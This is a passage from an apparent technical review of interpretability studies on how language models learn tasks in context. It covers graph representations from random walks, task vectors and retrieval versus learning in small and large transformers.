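The normalised energy gives little support to the plots. It was about 0.8 and rose slightly as the ring became clearer. On this scale, 16 unrelated vectors would score about 1.07, and one round of neighbour mixing in the toy model would lower their score to 0.40. The real representations are closer to the unrelated vectors, so most of the variation between words apparently does not depend on their places on the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues nevertheless describe the geometry and the behaviour as changing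 together.

#### Patching from one graph to the other

The causal experiments used pairs of prompts, one from each graph, that ended with the same word. The researchers measured the model's preference between the graphs as

Δ = average logit of the word's grid neighbours − average logit of its ring neighbours

They then copied the final word's hidden state from one prompt into the other, for example from the grid prompt into the ring prompt. In that case, an effect of 0 means the model's preference did not change, and 1 means it fully matched the preference under the grid prompt. Across 200 pairs of 1,400-token prompts, the average effect was 0.598 at layer 16, 0.860 at layer 26 and 0.987 at layer 30.

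An effect near 1 at layer 30 is almost inevitable in a model with 32 layers, because patching so late transfers the prediction regardless of how the model made it.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to rule out copying by separately measuring the preference for neighbours whose link to the final word had not appeared in the receiving prompt. This preference was negative at layer 16 (−2.8) but positive at layer 26 (0.5) and layer 30 (2.0). They interpret this as evidence that the patched state does more than reproduce transitions the model has been given.

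But these links were missing only from the receiving prompt. A 1,400-token walk on the grid crosses each edge nearly 60 times on average, so the source prompt would almost always have contained them. An induction head could have copied the right neighbours from the source prompt, and the patched state could then have transferred that information to the receiving prompt. A convincing test would withhold the same links from both prompts.

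#### Steering towards the grid

In the steering experiment, the researchers averaged the final hidden states from 1,000 prompts per graph and subtracted the ring average from the grid average. They added this vector to the final word's state in new ring prompts, at layers 20 to 28. At five times its original length, the vector recovered 0.449 of the difference in Δ between ring and grid prompts. The two controls, a random vector of the same length and a vector built from shuffled labels, recovered 0.019 and −0.006. Subtracting the vector moved the preference the other way by 0.192.

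The vector must therefore carry some information that distinguishes grid prompts from ring prompts, but that information may be quite general. Δ rises when the ring neighbours become less likely, even if the grid neighbours become no more likely, so a vector that only made the model less confident in the transitions in its prompt could raise Δ.

The ring prompt contains no walk on the grid, so the vector would have to supply the grid's layout to raise the scores of the right grid neighbours for every word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues report that the scores of specific neighbours missing from the prompt were hard to change with a single vector. This suggests that the vector mostly conveys a broad preference rather than the specific neighbours of each word.

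### Transitions that never appeared

Another way to test for copying is to ask the model for something it could not have copied. Hosseini and colleagues tried this twice with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One test used a five-word walk that had already appeared once near the start of a 1,024-token context. The earlier appearance raised the scores of valid neighbours by only 0.1 standard deviations. They conclude that the model does not rely solely on copying.

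This rules out heavy reliance on copying the whole five-word stretch, but the model could still rely heavily on copying single steps. Their 6-by-6 grid has 60 edges, and a walk of about 1,000 steps crosses each one about 17 times. One more crossing would make almost no difference to a head that copies one step at a time.

The result of the other attempt is harder to explain by exact copying. Hosseini and colleagues used a hidden 4-by-4 grid in which each node had four words with related meanings, such as four foods or four animals. At each step, the prompt showed one of the current node's words at random. The researchers left certain pairs of words from neighbouring nodes out of a 2,048-token context, then tested the model on those pairs. The model's preference for valid neighbours was 2.2 standard deviations higher with the long context than with a short one, compared with a 2.7 increase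 in the ordinary test.

The model had never seen these words follow each other, so it must have generalised from other pairs, but it could have done this without a map of the grid. If "cheese" had come before "horse" but "bread" never had, an induction head that matches words of similar meaning could still retrieve "horse" after "bread". Olsson and colleagues found heads with this sort of loose matching in a large model. The similarity between the foods would come from pretraining, and only the link between foods and animals from the prompt. Giving each node four unrelated words would be a stricter test, because the model would have to learn from the walk which words belong together. The experiment included no interventions, so it can't show which internal states produced the predictions.

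*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) changes the task instead. The model has to predict a word two steps away on the graph, because it could answer a one-step question by copying an adjacent word from the walk. The researchers also exclude questions whose answer appeared exactly two positions before or after the starting word, so the model has to combine steps from different parts of the walk. This is a more demanding use of the graph than next-word prediction, and it is closer to the tasks in which Lepori and colleagues found that models often could not use their in-context representations.

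## How far the finding extends: other tasks and other kinds of prompt

Lepori and colleagues tested whether a model that learns the layout of a grid from a long walk can use that layout for more than continuing the walk. They call a representation flexibly deployable if the model can use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. A representation of the grid could be deployable when the model continues the walk but inert when the model has to answer a question about the grid, meaning that the representation can be decoded but the model doesn't use it.

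### When the answer comes later

Chat models receive text in turns, with special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Lepori and colleagues used these turns to create a short delay. In one version of graph tracing, the walk formed the start of the model's reply, which the model only had to continue. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give a valid next word in a new reply.

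The Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models were tested on grids and lines, with 1,000 assignments of words to positions in each case. Each test used the context length at which the model's representations best matched the graph. The models reliably predicted a valid word when they continued the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message. Longer prompts of 1,500 words or pairs did not help.

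The representations matched the graph about equally well in both versions and, if anything, slightly better when the walk was in the user's message, so a poorer map can't explain the wrong answers. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the map is largely inert after the delay, but they infer this from the models' failures and did not intervene on the representations.

The copying account also predicts the failures. When the walk comes last, an induction head can match its final word directly. When the model has to start a reply, the final token is a formatting token that never appeared in the walk, so the model must first retrieve the walk's last word and then look up what can follow it. The experiment therefore shows that a good map does not guarantee a good answer, but not whether the map helps when the model succeeds.

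### Applying a rule to positions on the grid

Lepori and colleagues also designed a task called adaptive world modelling, which requires the layout itself. The model reads a walk and then a few examples of a rule that maps one position to another. In the grid that begins with "apple, house, box, rock", the rule "two steps down" gives these pairs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| apple | car |
| house | plane |
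| box | sun |
| rock | code |
| bird | egg |
| milk | opera |
| sand | ? |

The answer is "mango". To get it, the model has to infer the words' positions, identify the movement that the examples share, and apply it to a new word. Nothing about the words themselves explains the pairs, and the walk never goes directly from "sand" to "mango".

The open models reached about 40% accuracy on 4-by-4 grids, both for this rule and for a rule that moved one step down. For the one-step rule, a model could score 33% by picking at random among the words that appeared next to the input in the walk, without learning the rule. On lines, where most words have only two neighbours, the same strategy would score more than 50%.

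This strategy doesn't work for the two-step rule, but a model could use elimination instead. On a 4-by-4 grid, every input is in the top two rows and every output is in the bottom two, so the six examples use twelve different words. The query uses another, which leaves "math", "mango" and "phone". A model that picked one of these at random would be right 33% of the time, so an accuracy of 40% is only weak evidence that the models used the grid.

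The models' low scores seem to come mostly from having to extract the layout from a walk, rather than from having too few examples to learn the rule. To check this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with an explicit list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid.

The map is fainter in the rule examples, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models did not use it while learning the rule. Neighbour mixing is a simpler explanation for the fading. If the map mostly reflects the preceding word, it should fade as soon as the walk ends, because words in the examples rarely follow their neighbours on the map.

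The models might also have failed to connect the examples with the walk. To make the connection clearer, Lepori and colleagues put three rounds of walks and examples before the query, all with the same words in the same places, but accuracy was still poor.

### Models that reason in writing

A model that writes out its reasoning can also try to reconstruct the graph in text. Lepori and colleagues tested four such models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of them did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids.

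A line is much easier to reconstruct in writing than a grid. Each word in a line has at most two neighbours, so the model can link the pairs end to end. For a grid, it has to find an arrangement that satisfies all the neighbour relations at once.

When the prompt stated the layout, both Gemini models answered almost perfectly, so the rule was again not the obstacle. The researchers also asked these models to describe the structure behind a walk. The models often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, and the grading was lenient, since a description could count as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped positions to positions, improved their scores on the main task but did not make them perfect.

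Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often reduced its accuracy, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning, especially when it had to predict the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that in those cases Flash relied on its hidden states, which may already have reflected the graph, instead of on faulty written steps. They could not check this because these models' hidden states are not public.

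More recent models can do well on graphs in a prompt when they do not have to infer the layout. *Trace as State* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM-5.2 on GraphWalks, a benchmark of questions about graphs given as lists of edges. The models read each problem again with their earlier reasoning added to the prompt. Putting this reasoning before the graph rather than after it gave better results in 26 of 27 comparisons across GraphWalks and other long-context tests. GLM-5.2 correctly answered every question about which nodes lead to a given node when its reasoning came first.

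The order probably matters because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. Notes can therefore change how the model represents the graph only if they come before it. This may also be relevant to adaptive world modelling, where the whole walk comes before the task. However, the benchmark doesn't show whether these models could recover a grid from a random walk, because its prompts state the edges directly.

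### Demonstrations from other graphs

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* improved performance on the two-step task by including up to 32 complete demonstrations in the prompt before the query, each with its own walk, examples of the rule and final answer. The words changed places from one demonstration to the next, so a model could not reuse earlier answers. In a similar attempt, Lepori and colleagues had used only three rounds and kept the words in the same places.

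The main experiments used Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and five kinds of graph, including grids, a triangular lattice and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join). Demonstrations raised accuracy for every model on every graph, with diminishing returns as more were added. They helped even when they came from a different kind of graph than the query. Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 models also improved.

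The demonstrations could have helped the models build a better map or make better use of the one they had. To measure the map, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the hidden states which words were neighbours. The probe's accuracy and the normalised Dirichlet energy barely changed with the number of demonstrations, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a better map.

They next removed the directions the probe relied on, retrained the probe to find any remaining information about the graph, and removed that too, for 20 rounds. As a control, they removed the same number of unrelated directions and changed each hidden state by the same total amount. Removing the graph directions reduced the probability of the right answer more than the control did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations.

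This control is stronger than Ransome's, whose random directions contained very little of the hidden states. But as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't rule out that the graph directions also carry other information useful for the task. That information could include which word is which.

Two further measurements suggest that the models connected the examples more closely to the walk. The words in the query's own rule examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map degraded, reflected the graph better as the number of demonstrations increased. In the middle and later layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, the final token also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the examples.

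Some of the improvement comes from simple elimination, which the paper lists as one of several factors. After several demonstrations, a model can learn that the answer is always a word the examples have not used. On the 4-by-4 grid, elimination would still leave three candidates.

The demonstrations also shifted the hidden states of the walk, on average, in a direction almost perpendicular to the map, and a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations could not recover the graph from prompts without them. The paper argues that this shift puts the map where later layers can read it more easily. Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the probe's failure is better evidence than the angle of the shift that the map itself moved.

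In these results, the same kind of map contributed more to the answer when the prompt also showed how to use it, which suggests that being "inert" may not be a fixed property of a representation.

### Stories, question-and-answer lists and riddles

Most prompts have no underlying grid, so comparing them with random walks on a grid requires a measure that works without one. Hosseini and colleagues measured how straight a path the hidden states follow. This path had become straighter with more context when Gemma 2 read grid walks. Their plots of those walks also reproduced Park and colleagues' finding. With more context, the words' representations in late layers came to resemble the grid, while those in an early layer did not change.

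Stories gave a similar result to walks. The paths of narrative passages became straighter in the middle layers, but much less so when the researchers shuffled the words. With both stories and walks, the model continues a text whose earlier parts make the next words easier to predict.

Lists of demonstrations behaved differently. The researchers used prompts such as "Q: Latvia", followed on the next line by "A: Riga", with eight demonstrations before the query. They measured three parts of each demonstration separately and analysed only the prompts that the model answered correctly. These are the results for countries and capitals:

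| Part of the demonstration | Change in straightness |
|---|---|
| The question ("Q: Latvia") | Dropped sharply after the first demonstration, then levelled off |
| The line break and "A:" | Rose steadily with more demonstrations |
| The answer ("Riga") | No significant change |

In other tasks, such as finding the position of a fruit in a list of animals, the path through the formatting also became straighter, while the path through the answers did not change consistently. In multiple-choice riddles, after eight examples, the path became straighter through the options but about one standard deviation less straight through the answer.

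Hosseini and colleagues conclude that a model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of context. Their results show that the straightening seen in random walks is not a general sign of in-context learning. They are weaker evidence about what happens to the answers, because an answer like "Riga" is only a token or two long, which leaves little path to measure.

Straightness can also miss important, and possibly large, changes in the geometry of demonstration prompts. Li and colleagues found that a usable task vector forms at the colon after "A", but the straightness of the path there shows only that the formatting has become predictable, not which task the hidden state encodes.

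### Facts in order of mention

A prompt can also give words a new role by stating facts about them. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) studied short lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." When the question changes from what Alice eats to what Bob eats, the hidden state at the end of the prompt has to change too. The change might encode the name Bob, or that the relevant fact is second in the list.

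Zhou's hypothesis is that, in the middle-to-late layers, this hidden state is approximately

h = c + aₚ

Here c depends on the whole list, and aₚ depends only on the position p of the relevant fact. If this is right, a₁ and a₂ are the same for every list, and the difference between them turns a question about the first fact into one about the second. Reversing the order of the facts should reverse the direction of the change, even though the questions still name the same people.

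Zhou averaged the change over many lists to get an "ordinal vector". With new names, the change in Qwen2.5-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with this vector. When Zhou reversed the facts, the average change pointed almost the opposite way, with a similarity of −0.93.

Sentences with two subjects separate the order of the facts from the order of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three main models, the hidden state for a question about Carol was closer to the usual state for a second fact than for a third in more than 96% of cases.

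Zhou then tested whether the model uses this information. The prompts listed four facts and asked about one of them. Adding the vector for a different position to the hidden state should make the model answer with the fact at that position. In a separate test, Zhou copied the whole hidden state from another list, where the question concerned a fact at a different position. The table shows how often the model gave the answer for the new position, taken from its own list:

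| Model | Vector added | Whole state copied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 51.3% |

The two columns come from different sets of prompts. On the prompts used for copying, the vector did worse than copying in all three models (55.5% in Qwen, for example). Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

Copying the state rarely transferred the other list's full answer, so in these layers the state mainly indicates which fact to read. This changes in later layers. In Gemma, adding the vector worked 44.3% of the time after block 22 and never after block 23. The states soon began to carry the first word of the answer itself, and copying some of them produced hybrids such as "baked apple crumble", which takes its first word from one list and the rest from the other.

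This resembles the random-walk finding in that the prompt determines a spatial arrangement inside the model. For lists of up to eight facts, the positions form an ordered chain, with later positions closer together. The first fact was the easiest to reach with a vector, and facts in the middle were harder.

The two findings differ in other respects. The graph map is in the representations of the words, whereas the order of mention appears in the state that follows the question. Ransome found that the plane containing the graph map changed when the same words moved to new places, but lists with different names and contents share Zhou's positions. Position in a list would also be a poor label for words in a walk, because each word comes up many times. The order of mention is clearly deployable, because changing it changes which fact the model reports.

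The model must have acquired this system during pretraining, and Zhou followed its development in OLMo 2. After 5 billion tokens of training, the hidden state still varied with the person named in the question. By 42 billion tokens, it varied with the order of the facts, although the model answered only about half the questions correctly.

### Models that reuse their layers

The effect of a prompt may also depend on how the model is built. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 36-layer model with two that reuse computations. A grown model starts training with four layers and repeatedly duplicates its middle layers, and the copies then train independently. A looped model runs some layers more than once on every input. Theirs ran eight of its 28 distinct layers twice, which gave it the same effective depth as the others.

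The looped and grown models both improved more than the ordinary model as a text went on, partly because they were worse at predicting the earliest tokens. The looped model remained worse than the ordinary one throughout, but the grown model matched it after about 1,000 tokens and then did better. With eight demonstrations, the grown model also scored about 7 points higher on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

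A test with artificial languages is closer to graph tracing. Each sequence consisted of random walks through a small network of hidden states, and each step produced a symbol. Small grown and looped models predicted the legal next symbols of unfamiliar languages more accurately than an ordinary model of the same depth. Their advantage increased over the first few strings, so they seem to have learned each language from context faster.

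Kapl and colleagues traced part of the difference to induction heads. The twelve strongest induction heads in the grown model descended from four heads in the original four-layer version, and ten came from two of those four. When the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more accuracy on tasks with demonstrations than the ordinary model did. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for these tasks in all three models, as Yin and Steinhardt had found in ordinary transformers.

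Models that rely on context can be worse at recalling what they learned in training. In a task with images of handwritten characters, models could either memorise each character's label during training or read it from examples in the prompt. The grown and looped models remained better at using the examples but were worse than an ordinary 12-layer model at recalling labels from memory. The grown model performed much like the ordinary four-layer model it started from, so its reliance on context may come from starting with few layers rather than from the duplication of layers.

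The researchers also ran graph tracing on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 grids, but they measured only the probability of valid next words, not the shape of the representations. Looped models would be a good test of the repeated-mixing explanation. If each pass through the same layers mixes a word with its neighbours again, the grid should become clearer with every pass, which researchers could check by comparing the representations after one loop and after several.

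## Whether the model retrieves a known task or computes a new one

Even the grown and looped models that depend heavily on context can use a prompt only through abilities they acquired in training. Whether a model retrieves a task or learns it therefore depends on what it has stored.

### Facts, functions and procedures

A model could have stored a fact, meaning a single association, such as Paris being the capital of France. It could have stored a function that applies to many inputs, such as "give the antonym". Or it could have stored a procedure for using the prompt, such as repeating whatever followed the current word earlier in the prompt.

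The table applies this distinction to a familiar translation task, an arbitrary code invented in the prompt, and a random walk on a new graph.

| | Translation into French | Invented code | Walk on a new graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | From pretraining ("cheese" is "fromage") | From the prompt (Apple goes with 7) | From the prompt ("apple" is next to "bird") |
| Function | From pretraining (translate into French) | From the prompt (all the pairs) | From the prompt (all the neighbours) |
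| Procedure | From pretraining (find what the examples have in common) | From pretraining (find the earlier pair and copy its answer) | From pretraining (repeat what followed this word before) |

A useful way to distinguish task retrieval from task learning is by where the function comes from, which is pretraining for the translation task and the prompt for the other two. The procedure comes from pretraining in every case, so if using a stored procedure counted as task retrieval, no prompt could produce task learning.

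By this definition, a model that predicts a random walk by copying earlier transitions is learning a task from its prompt, even if it has no map of the graph. The dispute over whether the map drives the predictions is only about how the model learns the graph.

Some tasks fall in between. A prompt might use an invented code that moves each letter three places along the alphabet and then reverses the word. The model may never have seen this code, but it may know both steps. If so, it would retrieve the steps and learn from the prompt how to combine them.

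### The argument for retrieval

Results on task vectors and function vectors suggest the following argument:

1. A vector makes a model give correct answers in a prompt without demonstrations, for inputs that were not in the demonstrations that produced the vector.
2. Those demonstrations do not contain the answers either.
3. The answers must therefore come from the model's weights, and the vector only selects which stored knowledge to use.

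The dummy queries used by Hendel and colleagues and the averaging used by Todd and colleagues support the first premise well. The second premise is true of the tasks in these studies. For example, you can't work out the capital of Peru from a list of other countries and their capitals.

The conclusion doesn't follow for every task, because a model can sometimes work out an answer that neither the demonstrations nor the weights contain. Suppose the examples follow the rule y = 2x₁ − x₂, and the vector encodes the numbers 2 and −1. For the input (5, 3), the model can calculate the answer, 7, without having stored it. Yang, Lin and colleagues found task vectors that carried this kind of information in small transformers trained on such problems. The argument also needs the premise that nobody could derive the answer from the demonstrations, which is true for capitals and translations but not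 for arithmetic rules.

A more general objection is that researchers have mostly extracted vectors for tasks that the models already knew, such as common translations and verb forms. Success on these tasks shows that a vector can select a known function, but not whether it can also carry a new one.

Tests with unfamiliar mappings are rarer. Zheng and colleagues found failures with an arbitrary rule, and Jhingran found them with lists of pairs. These results fit the retrieval argument, but they don't show that a vector is too small to hold a new mapping. Assigning one of ten digits to each of ten words takes only about 33 bits of information, and a hidden state has thousands of coordinates. The failures may instead come from how the model writes such a mapping into one state and reads it out again.

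### From random labels to task recognition

The debate is older than task vectors. In 2021, Xie and colleagues described in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, a model learns in pretraining that each document has an underlying concept, such as its topic or format, which it has to infer in order to predict the text. When it reads demonstrations, it infers the concept they share in the same way. Its prediction is then a weighted average:

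P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, concept) × P(concept | prompt)

The second factor is the posterior, the probability of each concept given the prompt. Demonstrations change these probabilities, but the concepts come from pretraining. If the sum covers only tasks that appeared in training, the process is task retrieval.

Min and colleagues appeared to confirm this view in 2022. When they replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks fell surprisingly little. A model that learned the mapping from the demonstrations should have failed. But randomly labelled film reviews still show that the task is to judge reviews and that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative", which may be all the information needed by a model that already knows how to judge reviews. Random labels would make an invented code impossible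 to learn, because the model could learn it only from correct pairs.

In 2023, Pan and colleagues separated two abilities that ordinary demonstrations mix together. They tested task recognition by using random labels, and task learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols whose meanings the model had to infer from the examples. Task recognition improved little with larger models or more demonstrations, while task learning improved with both. Wei and colleagues found in the same year that larger models were better at following demonstrations that contradicted the models' prior knowledge.

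*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reports a more recent test of this kind, in which Llama-3.1-8B received sentences about finance with the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. With enough examples the model adopted the new meanings, although it needed many more than it did to adopt a persona. So labels can matter a great deal, and the random-label result applies when recognising the task is enough.

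### Small transformers with known training tasks

It is hard to tell whether a large language model's pretraining data included a given task, because nobody can search the data for every form the task might take. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by training small transformers on artificial tasks, so the researchers know which tasks were in the training data.

#### Recognising a chain or counting its transitions

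*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* uses Markov chains as tasks. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The researchers trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a chosen number of chains, K, each with ten states and its own table of probabilities. They then tested the networks on new chains as well.

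A simplified case with two states, A and B, shows how recognition differs from learning. Suppose that training included only two chains. After A, the first moves to B with a probability of 0.9 and the second with a probability of 0.3. A new sequence has moved from A to B both times that A appeared. Considering only these moves, and starting with equal odds, the posterior for the first chain is

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.3²) = 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.9

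A network that recognises chains would then predict B after A with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

A network that counts transitions does not need to store the trained chains. If it smooths its counts with one imaginary observation of each state, it gives B a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75.

Recognition makes good use of a short context when the chain is familiar. But it can only mix the two chains from training, so its predicted probability of moving from A to B always stays between 0.3 and 0.9. If a new chain moved from A to B 10% of the time, a network that relied on recognition would settle on 0.3 however long the sequence, while one that counted transitions would approach 0.1.

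The trained transformers used both strategies, depending on how many chains they had seen in training:

| Chains in training | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The network learns to recognise the trained chains and does badly on new ones |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The network first learns to count transitions, which works on any chain, and later switches to recognition if training continues |
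| More than about 7,000 | The network continues to count transitions |

The upper threshold was extrapolated from how long the switch took as the number of chains increased. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the networks had memorised, was about 5,000.

The strategies use different circuits. Counting relies on an induction circuit. For recognition, the network turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

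φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Here λ is the vector for a pair, and φ is the task vector. The final MLP combines φ with the current state to make the prediction. The researchers call the circuit a task recognition head.

The vector for a pair can't be the sum of one vector for each of its states. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB contain A and B equally often, so averaging such sums would give almost the same result for both, even though B follows every A in the first sequence but not the second. The circuit therefore needs the first MLP to encode each pair as a unit.

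The researchers confirmed the role of φ by taking task vectors from sequences generated by one set of chains and patching them in while the network read other sequences. The network then predicted as if the current state belonged to the chain the vector came from.

They also tested whether the vector encodes how often each transition had occurred or the posterior over the trained chains. They trained linear decoders to recover each kind of information and compared them with decoders for vectors optimised to carry one or the other. The chain's identity was easier to recover than expected from a record of transitions, at least when the number of chains was small enough for the network's size, but the transition frequencies were not easier to recover than expected. In these networks, then, the task vector represents which known task is likely, as the Bayesian account predicts.

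#### Why one strategy wins

Near the lower threshold, the strategy a network learned depended on chance. When the researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random starting weights, some developed the counting circuit early and others never did.

They explain this as a race between two circuits, in which the one that becomes useful first receives more of the later training and the other falls behind. To test this, they slowed the formation of the counting circuit, which roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the current chain, which made memorisation easier, raised the threshold about tenfold. The ability to learn new tasks from a prompt therefore depends partly on which circuit forms faster, not only on which would eventually perform better.

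The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, the number of chains a network could usefully store grew almost exponentially with the dimension of the task vector. Removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the vector reduced that number by a factor of ten. The bottleneck was mainly converting the vector back into transition probabilities, not identifying the chain.

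The simplified circuit predicted new chains almost as well as the best counting method when it was trained on very many chains and its task vector had at least about 100 dimensions, enough for every pair of the ten states. It had no induction head, so the vector must have carried the transition statistics themselves. The same design retrieves stored tasks after training on a few chains and learns new ones after training on many, so the presence of a task vector is not enough to tell whether a model is retrieving a stored task.

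#### Mixtures of known tasks and a second mode

In that study, all the training chains appeared equally often. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* also looks at training in which some tasks are much more common than others. It uses three kinds of problem: rolls of a biased die, linear regression with six weights, and Markov chains with six states.

The first experiments used only three tasks of each kind, for example three dice with different biases. The researchers defined a task vector as the average hidden state for a task in a long context, minus the average over all tasks. They found that the hidden state at position t was approximately

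hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σ βₖθₖ + ν

Here μₜ is the overall average at that position, θₖ is the vector for task k, and ν depends on the current token. The weights βₖ are positive and sum to one, so the state lies in a triangle whose corners are the three task vectors. It starts near the middle and moves towards one corner as evidence builds up. The weights closely followed the posterior probabilities of the tasks, which the researchers could calculate exactly.

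They tested whether the network uses these weights by replacing them with random mixtures and comparing its predictions with those the new mixture should produce. For Markov chains, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two fell from 0.23 to 0.06. Predictions based only on the most probable task in the mixture would have given a divergence of 0.09, so the network does blend the tasks. Swapping the vectors of two tasks gave 0.14, so each corner of the triangle represents a specific task.

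The researchers next trained networks on sequences in which three major tasks accounted for 90% of the data and up to 1,024 minor tasks made up the rest. They tested them on the major tasks and on new ones. Networks trained with few minor tasks treated every sequence as a mixture of tasks they had been trained on, while those trained with many could make predictions on new tasks using statistics of the sequence itself, such as how often each face of the die had come up.

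The hidden states for new tasks also moved during training. At first they overlapped considerably with the span of the major task vectors, but in networks with many minor tasks the overlap later fell close to zero. This agrees with the limit the researchers proved for stored task vectors.

They then disrupted each set of directions separately. The table shows how much of the benefit from context the network lost. A loss of more than 100% means the network did worse than it would have with no useful context.

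| Problem | Task-vector directions disrupted: major tasks | Task-vector directions disrupted: new tasks | Other directions disrupted: major tasks | Other directions disrupted: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Each intervention damaged one ability and mostly spared the other, so it is unlikely that either simply harmed the network in general. This is much better evidence than a comparison with random directions alone. The right angle between the two sets is less informative, because the researchers looked for the second set only among directions perpendicular to the task vectors. They also subtracted more than the full component along the second set, which reverses that component instead of removing it, so the size of the damage may overstate how much the network normally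 depends on those directions.

A network learns to use the context when it sees each task too rarely to memorise it. In the main experiments, adding minor tasks increased variety but also left less training data for each one. With the amount of data per task held constant, networks trained on as many as 256 minor tasks still relied on retrieval. The switch to using the context came at about 32 minor tasks in the narrowest networks and nearly 400 in the widest, because larger networks can memorise more.

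This adds to the explanation based on a race between circuits. In both studies, more tasks meant fewer examples of each, which slowed memorisation and left more time for a general method to develop. The unequal task frequencies in the second study also let one network both retrieve common tasks and learn new ones from context.

### Belief updating in large models

For large language models, researchers have to look for signs of the same processes without a list of training tasks. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* treats a model's behaviour as a belief in one concept over its alternative. In the main experiments, the concept was one of five personas that the models rarely adopt by default. Each example asked whether the model would say a certain statement and gave the answer that fitted the persona. If p is the probability of answering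 a new question in keeping with the persona, the proposed formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−α) + am

N is the number of examples and m is the strength of an added steering vector. The other four numbers are fitted to the model's behaviour: the initial belief b, the weight γ of the evidence, the rate α at which further examples lose influence, and the effect a of steering. The researchers interpret steering as a change in the model's prior, its initial belief, and examples as evidence that updates it.

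Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = ½. Without steering, the model becomes more likely than not to follow the persona after 16 examples, since √16 = 4. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, this happens after four. A small change in either the examples or the vector can therefore switch the model from one behaviour to the other.

The formula's predictions correlated with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B at an average of 0.98 across the five personas. The formula fitted the 70-billion-parameter version just as well, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The relationship no longer held under very strong steering, where answers approached chance.

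The formula summarises well how examples and steering combine, but it can't show that the model is retrieving a concept, because a similar curve can describe both retrieval and learning. The researchers tested it on steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, not on new tasks. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would also count each example equally in this setting, but language models don't, so the researchers added the discount α. Most importantly, the formula predicted the experiment with swapped sentiment labels almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96. The model probably knew the personas from pretraining, but it had to get the particular swap of labels from the prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also adapted the formula to walks on invented graphs.

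*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* looks for the belief inside the model. The researchers gave the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements from one of three personas and expressed its hidden state as a mixture of three persona vectors. The weight on the right persona rose from one third to 0.95. This resembles the triangle in the small networks, but there is no true posterior to compare it with. Because the weights on the three personas had to sum to one, any state that increasingly reflected the right persona would have produced a similar rise. The researchers did not test whether changing the weights changes the model's answers.

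### Kinds of answer and particular pairings

A model given an invented code that pairs words with numbers must recognise that the answers are numbers and remember which number goes with which word. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, calls the general type of task the schema and the specific pairings the bindings, and argues that models handle them by separate mechanisms.

To transfer a schema, Kim ran a prompt that paired names with foods and another that paired names with sports, then copied the output of one late MLP from the first run into the second. The model's predictions shifted towards foods in every trial. To transfer a binding, Kim used two prompts that paired the same name with different sports, such as Tim with basketball in one and tennis in the other. Copying the whole hidden state at a late layer made the model give the other prompt's answer in 62% of cases.

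These experiments don't establish a double dissociation, although Kim describes the result as one. A double dissociation requires one intervention that changes the schema but not the bindings, and another that does the reverse, as in the table of disrupted directions above. Kim instead compares the success rates of two interventions on two different measures. The schema test is much easier to pass, because a shift towards any of 50 food-related words counts, while the binding test requires one exact answer. Both interventions also came late enough that they may have transferred part of the answer.

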